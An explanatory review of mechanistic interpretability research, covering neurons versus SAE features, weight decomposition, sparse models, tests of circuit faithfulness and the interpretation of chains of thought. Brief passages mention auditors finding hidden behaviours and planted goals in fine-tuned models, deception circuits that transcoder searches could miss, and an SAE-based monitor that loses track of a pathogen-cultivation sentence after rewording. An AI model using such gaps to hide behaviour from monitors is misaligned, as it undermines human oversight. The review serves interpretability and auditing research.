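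In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For every token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts the router had chosen, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one far more important than any other.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and described them in words. Using only a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could possibly repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

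Telling text that activates a neuron from random text is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what the neuron detects. The simulation is harder, but it covers strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published in late November through Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports using neurons as units. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it is active on a prompt about a password cracker and on another about the author of a Gospel. But it adds the token "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two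 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. They steered models with single neurons about as well as with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Objections to the neuron case

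The most detailed challenge concerns scale. Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

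| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire left one part of its model untouched, an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If researchers rank all the neurons together, it needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent cleanness came from the router. A neuron looks selective when it only ever receives tokens that the router has already sorted, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The authors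 have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and their test of Cammarata's 90% is still to come.

These counts help explain why three well-known researchers were unmoved by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Arora and colleagues thank Potts for comments on a draft of their paper, so he is not opposed to neurons as such. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and said the post gives people an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant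 change to the big picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), from IBTimes UK, reports that Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata replied that some readers have taken his claims too far. He does not regard the result as a full solution and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

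Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose main function a person can name, while Hilton's is the share of the model's workings that anyone understands. Even if researchers could describe 97% of neurons correctly, and the errors were evenly spread, the largest Gemma 3 model would still use more than 8,000 neurons per token that they had described wrongly or not at all. They would also still have to work out how the other 277,000 act together.

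Another limit is that these neurons are all in MLPs, so a description in terms of neurons has to treat attention's movement of information between tokens separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that networks compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greatest, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If that is right, neurons could be good units for MLPs, but the information that passes between layers would still need a different description.

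In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that the field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail in those situations. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to commercial models whose architectures are secret.

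### Curved structures

Neurons and SAE features both represent a concept as present to a greater or lesser degree, but some concepts have more structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that several language models represent the days of the week in a circle, with each day one seventh of a turn from the next. To answer "two days from Monday", a model can rotate the point for Monday by two sevenths of a turn and reach Wednesday. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

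Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters it has written on the current line to break the line in time. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Learned features cover the curve piece by piece, each active for a certain range of counts.

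This could explain splitting. An SAE can only use straight directions, so it needs many of them to cover a curve, and a larger dictionary uses more. These divisions may not correspond to anything in the network. If the curve is the true unit, moving an activation along it should change the model's answer step by step, while moving it off the curve should give confused results. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle in two models and found that both use it for this arithmetic.

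Curves are generally hard to find. Days and character counts have an obvious order, so researchers know what shape to expect, but nobody knows what shape "deception" would have. A flexible enough curve can also pass through any set of points, so a good fit is weak evidence without an intervention.

### Components of the weights

All of these units describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Weight decomposition tries to split up the computation itself. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

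W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Training is also meant to ensure that only a few pieces matter for any given input, and that removing the others, wholly or partly and in random combinations, leaves the output almost unchanged. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, which rules out the kind of reconstruction error an SAE makes. The method applies to the matrices in attention blocks as well.

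Unlike the other approaches, it therefore predicts which weights a researcher could delete without affecting a given behaviour. But the search is difficult, and the 2025 experiments used small networks, most of them built so that the researchers knew the right answer. The result also depends on how the researchers balance the conditions against each other.

VPD, a later method from Goodfire, splits up a language model's parameters. Linsefors notes that it produced fewer active pieces in MLPs than there are neurons, and takes this as evidence against superposition there. If an MLP held many more mechanisms than neurons, a successful decomposition should need more pieces than neurons. But a decomposition that misses rarely used mechanisms would also give a low count, so the argument depends on how complete VPD's decomposition is.

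### Building cleaner units from the start

Developers could also avoid the search by training networks whose units are simple to begin with. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

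For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one MLP neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another tells single marks from double ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, and the model produces the matching mark. The researchers checked that this circuit was enough for the task and that the model failed without it.

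Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to study the ordinary one, but had only early results.

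Sparsity can require less compute if it applies to which neurons are active instead of to the weights. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert in a mixture-of-experts model to a single neuron and selects a tiny fraction of them for each token. Schug reports that this can improve both efficiency and interpretability if the experts' usual nonlinear step is removed. The design does not produce the small circuits found in the OpenAI models, because each neuron can still connect to everything in the residual stream. But developers are far more likely to adopt a design that saves computation, and Arora and colleagues suggest that commercial architectures are already moving towards sparser MLPs for reasons other than interpretability.

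### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies compares all four candidates on the same model. A decisive test would use an open model whose training data is public, so that researchers could train several copies from different random starts. Separate teams would each use one kind of unit to explain the same behaviours, including a recalled fact, a count, a refusal and something that depends heavily on attention. Every team would have the same limit on the total length of its explanation, including the descriptions of each unit and connection, because otherwise a team could always improve its score by adding units.

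Referees would then change the model in ways that favour no team, such as copying a whole layer's activations from one prompt to another or fine-tuning the model on new data. The teams would have to predict the new outputs in advance, including on prompts unlike any they had studied. They would repeat this on a copy trained from a different random start and, as a control, on an untrained network. A method that found equally convincing units in the untrained network would lose credit for its labels. Testing each method on a small network with a known mechanism would show whether it can recover that mechanism.

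If short explanations built from neurons predicted as well as those built from SAE features, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for this purpose. If the neuron explanations became accurate only with tens of thousands of neurons, Cammarata could be right about individual neurons and Hilton could be right that the model remains largely unexplained. If curves worked better for explaining counting and neurons for explaining facts, researchers would have to choose units separately for each computation. If weight components gave the shortest accurate explanations but changed completely from one trained copy of the model to the next, they would be useful for studying a particular model but would not be the units that training reliably produces.

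## How can an explanation be shown to be true?

An explanation of a network can sound right, pass a sensible test and still be wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example, the explanation that 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, store facts about capitals. In the test, the model had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. When Yavuz set the 12 neurons' activations to zero, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the preference on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

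Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals, and the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information specific to Paris. They supplied a roughly constant signal that the model needed to answer well. The comparison with random neurons had shown that the chosen group mattered, but it couldn't show what the group did.

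Readable descriptions are even weaker evidence than this, because several methods also produce them for networks with random weights. Explanations therefore need tests they could fail.

### What to test

Four properties matter most:

- An explanation is **faithful** if it matches the computation that the model performs.
- It is **complete** if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, including parts that matter only when others fail.
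- It is **stable** if researchers reach the same explanation after changing something that should make no difference, such as the wording of the prompts.
- It is **causally valid** if changing a part of the model has the effect that the explanation predicts.

Researchers have not agreed on one list of criteria for judging whether an explanation is true. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from two common tests: removing a circuit should damage performance, and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour. It adds that the same parts should recur across examples of a task, and that the circuit should differ from those for unrelated tasks.

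Circuit explanations are often unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard discovery method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit evidence does not hold up under defensible changes in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable in function. A regulator who received one circuit diagram could not tell that another competent analyst might have drawn a different one.

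### The faithfulness ratio

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness through the model's outputs. They first choose a score for the behaviour. If the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the score could be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They then compare three versions of the model: the full model, the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and a version with everything ablated. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with something uninformative, such as zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated prompt. The usual ratio is

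faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full-model score − ablated score).

If the circuit scores 3.6, the ablated model 0 and the full model 4.0, the circuit on its own recovers (3.6 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 90% of the effect.

Averaging can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on every prompt, while the circuit scores 5.6 on half of them and 2.4 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 4.0, so the ratio of the two averages is a perfect 1.0, even though the circuit's score is off by 1.6 on every prompt.

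A high ratio can also hide a backup pathway. Imagine a model in which one route normally produces most of the behaviour, and a second route becomes active only when the first one fails. The scores might look like this:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 |
| Main route alone | 3.6 |
| Everything except the main route | 3.2 |
| Everything ablated | 0 |

The main route has a faithfulness of 0.9. If it were nearly the whole mechanism, removing it from the full model should leave a score of about 0.4. The score is actually 3.2 because the backup takes over. The usual ratio doesn't capture this, since the test that isolates the main route also switches off the backup. If a developer disabled the main route to prevent the behaviour, most of the behaviour would remain.

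Real models have backup components. Yavuz points to the name-completion circuit in GPT-2, where some attention heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. Other researchers found that later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones, which they called the Hydra effect. To test whether a circuit is complete, researchers can remove it from the full model and see how much of the behavior remains. In a stricter test, they remove the same part from both the circuit and the full model and check whether both change in the same way.

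A second experiment by Yavuz shows how common such alternatives can be. It builds on an example from Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but switches to "Simba", the answer to the first step, when researchers remove 18 neurons. Yavuz tested three smaller models on similar questions. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into a run on the whole question. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

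A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the preference. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results. A statement such as "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can therefore be true of the group but misleading about which neurons the model needs.

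### Three explanations of the same network

Researchers misinterpret small models as well as large ones. Three teams studied networks with a single hidden layer and came to different conclusions about how the networks work.

The networks learned group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations or shuffles. The main example uses the 120 possible shuffles of five items. Given any two, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians have studied it thoroughly.

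Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. In mathematics, each shuffle *a* can have a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) is the matrix of the combined shuffle *ab*. On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*, because the product is then the identity matrix. The evidence looked strong. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the parts of the network that the algorithm needed destroyed performance, and removing the rest did no harm.

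In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of a single number that records whether a shuffle is even or odd. They found neurons that sort shuffles into cosets, which are sets such as "all shuffles that put item 5 in place 1".

One such neuron helps to check whether item 5 ends up in place 1 after both shuffles. This happens only if the first shuffle moves item 5 to the place from which the second shuffle takes its first item. The neuron represents the five places as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts one shuffle's number from the other's, so the result is zero exactly when the places match. Checks like this for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to identify the answer.

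This account led to an unusual prediction. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a single neuron gives the same output for some mismatches as for matches. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should remove this ambiguity and improve the network, even though the network was never trained with the absolute value. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. They argued that the matrix account did not predict this result, and that most of the evidence for that account fitted theirs equally well.

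Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left many of the weights undetermined. In the new account, the neurons use a small set of vectors that every shuffle only rearranges. For the most important family of matrices, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Any neuron built from such a set shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

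The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the family learned more often and at least 100 for the other.

To check how much the earlier interventions had proved, Wu and colleagues also repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before. Failing such a test can be strong evidence against an explanation, but passing it is weaker evidence in favor.

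One test is to turn each explanation into a proof that the network is accurate. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in that network. It then calculates how much this lead could shrink in the real network, by adding the largest possible errors in the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. If the lead is 5 and can shrink by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. If the lead could shrink by 7, the program can't guarantee that the answer is right. It counts in the explanation's favour if the program can guarantee high accuracy in less time than trying every input would take.

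On 100 networks trained on shuffles of five items, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every case. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. In many of the failures, the network did depart from the new explanation, so the test had exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might exist. Scaling the method to language models would be very hard, because the program has to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

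### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network computes a particular intermediate value. Like activation patching, it swaps activations from one run into another, but the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and uses it to predict the exact output after the swap.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher picks the activations that supposedly hold S and runs the network on two inputs:

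- On 1, 2, 3 the hypothesis gives S = 3 and an answer of 6.
- On 4, 5, 6 it gives S = 9 and an answer of 15.

The researcher then runs the first input again, but with the chosen activations copied from the second. If these activations hold S and nothing else that matters, the network should compute 9 + 3 and answer 12, which is the answer to neither original question. An answer of 15 would suggest that the activations also carry c. An answer of 6 would suggest that the network does not get S from them. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted result, so it is 0.92 if 92 of 100 swaps succeed.

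Even a perfect result does not guarantee that the algorithm is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Two candidate algorithms tested on this network both reached an accuracy of 1, each in several places. Many circuits also reproduced the network's outputs without error, and single circuits had several valid interpretations.

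Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases, so few swaps could distinguish the algorithms. Bigger tasks allow more tests, but there are also more places to find a match in a bigger network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size. Its own results suggest that the problem persists in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

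### Comparing methods

Teams choose their own tasks and scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), has two tracks and compares methods on the same four tasks and five models.

The first is for methods that find circuits. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a method that reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with few connections scores higher than one that needs many. The best methods either estimated each component's importance or used optimisation to learn which components to keep.

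The second track uses interchange interventions to evaluate methods that locate an intermediate value. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples where the value is known to learn which directions in activation space hold it. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. This agrees with DeepMind's finding that probes beat SAEs when researchers already know what they are looking for.

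A contest on the benchmark brought further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that circuits improved when entrants combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. On the second track, methods that could learn nonlinear relationships did substantially better. That result calls for some caution, because a more flexible method has more ways to fit a value that the network does not compute.

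Progress on such a benchmark matters only if a higher score indicates a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tasks in ordinary language models and on ten small models with known mechanisms. It compared circuits of equal size, so that a circuit could not score higher just by including more of the model.

Unlike the ratio above, their faithfulness score measures how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs match the model's. They then judged which circuit was better by a separate test on new prompts, which in most tasks measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. The two measures can disagree. For example, circuit A might give the model's answer on 95 out of 100 prompts and circuit B on 90, but B would have the better faithfulness score if its probabilities were closer to the model's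 on average.

When Geng and colleagues ablated with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the method used to find the circuits. In those pairs, the worse circuit usually gave the model's answer only one or two percentage points less often than the better one. When they ablated with zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average gap was almost 12 points.

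Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, so the score partly reflects how well the circuit works on unnatural inputs. To test this, they took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each error. In 96 cases, they found a combination that also corrected the ranking on new prompts. The experiment shows that context distortion can produce wrong rankings, but not how many errors it causes in general, because the researchers selected the cases and searched for a repair.

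Their standard for the "better" circuit is also limited, because it too involves running the circuit with activations from other prompts, and because a circuit can give the right answers through the wrong mechanism. The published human-made circuits varied greatly by this standard. The one for name completion gave GPT-2's answer 99% of the time, while one for completing Python documentation gave its model's answer only 34% of the time.

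### Explaining a substitute

Many recent explanations trace circuits through SAEs or transcoders that replace parts of the model. These replacements can produce the same results as the model by a different method, just as different algorithms can sort the same list.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input number, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative:

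|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same two parts. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this input and output the whole answer, even though the original network had memorised nothing. Training favoured this shortcut because it used one active feature instead of the three that the real method needed.

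As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, while the memorising feature makes three outputs depend on three inputs at once. Adding a penalty for mismatches removed that feature. Olah describes the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a model with superposition.

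A further weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that they can omit intermediate steps, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Cutting the connection between the original network's layers makes it fail, which shows that the network depends on the second step even though the transcoder's circuit omits it.

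The sparsity penalty again explains the shortcut. Having an active feature write to one more layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in the later layer adds more. The forum post on these experiments also reports a test for the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had a similar number in every layer. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits. One commenter on the post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on inputs other than true and false.

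These shortcuts limit what an auditor can conclude from a search that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor traces circuits through a model's transcoders and finds none for deception. The original model may still have one, because the transcoders may compute the same outputs differently or lack a feature for the relevant concept. A positive finding is easier to check, because the auditor can change the corresponding activations in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. A search that finds nothing identifies no activations to change, but audits of models with planted goals can at least measure how often a search misses something known to be there.

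Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to replace average-case checks on substitutes with guarantees. They first showed how fragile features can be by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, using SAEs and transcoders for five open models. When they replaced one word with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of substitute. After a full paraphrase, only about 5 to 14 did. In one example, the features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would have missed the danger.

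The formal part sets a limit, δ, on how far a substitute can be from the original. Each coordinate of an SAE's reconstruction must be within δ of the true activation, and each coordinate of a transcoder's output must be within δ of the MLP's output. The guarantee covers every activation in a small region around those that a sentence and its rewordings produce, including untested ones. A verification program proves an upper bound on the difference, and a search for bad cases shows how large it can actually get.

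In GPT-2, the authors proved that the SAE for layer 1 stays within 1 of the original on average, which is about as much as rewording the sentence changes the activations. The gap widened in later layers, and the search also found larger errors there, so the growth is not merely a weakness of the proof. Special training reduced the proven limit for a layer-6 SAE by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to survive rewording. The model may be partly responsible, since replacing a single word changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

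Despite its title, the paper does not prove that faithful substitutes are impossible. Its guarantees apply to one layer at a time, within regions built from sampled rewordings, and most of its results are for GPT-2. At layer 6, the region is about five times too small to join the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. A small δ limits only the difference in outputs, so it does not establish that the mechanism is the same. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful substitute can be incomplete if it has no feature for something unsafe.

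### Should there be only one correct explanation?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges an assumption behind much research on units and circuits, that a network has a single true structure. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. On this view, when a larger SAE splits one feature into several, the broad feature and the narrow ones may both be legitimate. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose.

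This answers only part of the challenge from Méloux and colleagues, who looked for conflicting explanations and found some that describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different intermediate steps. The team suggests that researchers could either accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network well enough, or adopt stricter criteria that rule out more candidates.

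The group-operations networks are a reason to look for further tests before accepting several explanations of the same network. The matrix and coset accounts seemed to be rivals, but each turned out to describe part of a larger structure. Researchers would have missed that structure if they had accepted both accounts because each passed its own tests.

The importance of uniqueness also depends on how an explanation will be used. Someone who wants to steer a model on familiar prompts can work with any of several circuits that have been shown to do this. But when the goal is to predict what the model will do in a new situation, it is a problem if the surviving explanations make different predictions, and the next experiment should test a case where those predictions differ. Until then, the safest conclusions are those that all the surviving explanations share. For the *Lion King* question,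 Yavuz checked four different groups of four neurons that could each make Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". The same two neurons were in every group, so the evidence that they matter is stronger than the evidence for any of the other ten.

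## How can a long chain of reasoning be explained?

Most circuits described so far explain a single forward pass, one run of the network that turns the existing text into scores for the next token. Reasoning models use thousands of forward passes on one question. Before they answer, they write a chain of thought in which they try approaches, check results and change course. Each pass takes in all the earlier text, so an explanation of the pass that produced the final answer may show only that the model copied the answer from a few lines earlier.

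### Why tools for one forward pass fall short

Researchers use activation patching and attribution graphs to study how a model processed the text so far, taking that text as given. A reasoning model wrote most of that text itself, so the text needs explaining too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes several obstacles to explaining the whole chain.

After each pass, the model picks the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. If "Wait" has a probability of 30% and "So" has 70%, two runs on the same question can diverge at this word and stay different. The choice is also not differentiable, because the token doesn't change gradually as the probabilities change. If the probability of "Wait" rises to 31%, most runs still produce the same token, and the rest switch abruptly to a different one. Many methods estimate a component's importance by calculating how a tiny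 change in it would alter the output, and this calculation fails at a sampled token.

Sampling also lets later layers affect earlier ones. Within one pass, layer 40 can't influence layer 10, and attribution graphs rely on this to trace a result back through the layers. But layer 40 affects which token is sampled, and layer 10 processes that token in the next pass.

The computation is also much longer. A model with 50 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, can do about 100 sequential steps in a single pass. Over a chain of 1,000 tokens, it can do about 100,000, which allows far more complex algorithms.

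If researchers test a chain of reasoning by editing one sentence and keeping the rest, the model has to continue from a text it would probably never have written. If they let the model rewrite everything after the edit, it may take a completely different route, which makes the new chain hard to compare with the original.

Patching can be extended to many positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, 2026) follows attention heads across the generated tokens and patches groups of heads together. The results suggest that heads spread across the network jointly support the reasoning. But knowing which heads contribute to an answer doesn't explain why the model abandoned one approach for another.

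### Which step needs explaining?

To illustrate the difficulty, DeepMind's team describes a model that writes 50 sentences of a wrong approach to a maths problem before solving it. Any of several later steps could be the one to explain.

| What the model writes next | Why this might be the step to explain |
|---|---|
| "Wait, I'm not too sure about that." | The hard part may have been doubting the first approach at all. |
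| Five sentences of checking, then a remark that the result seems wrong | The hard part may have been finding the mistake. |
| A proposal to try another approach | The hard part may have been thinking of a plan that works. |
| 40 sentences of correct working, then the answer | The answer appears here for the first time. |
| 15 sentences of checking, then the answer again | The model may rely on the answer only once it has checked it. |
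| The final answer, after the chain | This is the output that the user receives. |

Suppose a researcher studies the forward pass that first produced the answer and finds that it combined the last two sentences of working. Even if correct, this explanation leaves out the other 38 sentences and the decision to change approach. The check might have been essential or made no difference. The model might even have memorised the answer or computed it afresh, without using the chain. The team believes researchers can make progress on such cases but does not know a satisfactory way to reverse engineer this one.

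### Resampling a chain of thought

One way to choose a step is to ask where writing a different sentence would have changed the outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) test this by resampling. They cut the chain just before a sentence and let the model write the rest 100 times. They then cut it just after the sentence, do the same, and compare the final answers. They leave out continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning, because these provide little evidence of the sentence's importance.

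For example, suppose that 80 of 100 continuations are correct when the sentence stays, and 35 of 100 are correct when the model replaces it:

effect = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.06

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off because the number of continuations is limited. Going about two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.33 to 0.57, so the sentence clearly matters. If the filter for similar meanings left only 50 of the replaced continuations, the standard error would be about 0.08. An effect of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from chance with samples of this size.

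Bogdan and colleagues use a more general measure of the difference between two sets of answers, because a maths question has many possible wrong answers. Their chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average chain needs 14,400 continuations. If the average continuation is half as long as the chain, the model has to write about 30 million tokens.

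The study covered 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Its chances of success fell until sentence 13, where it began to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. It eventually reached the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started.

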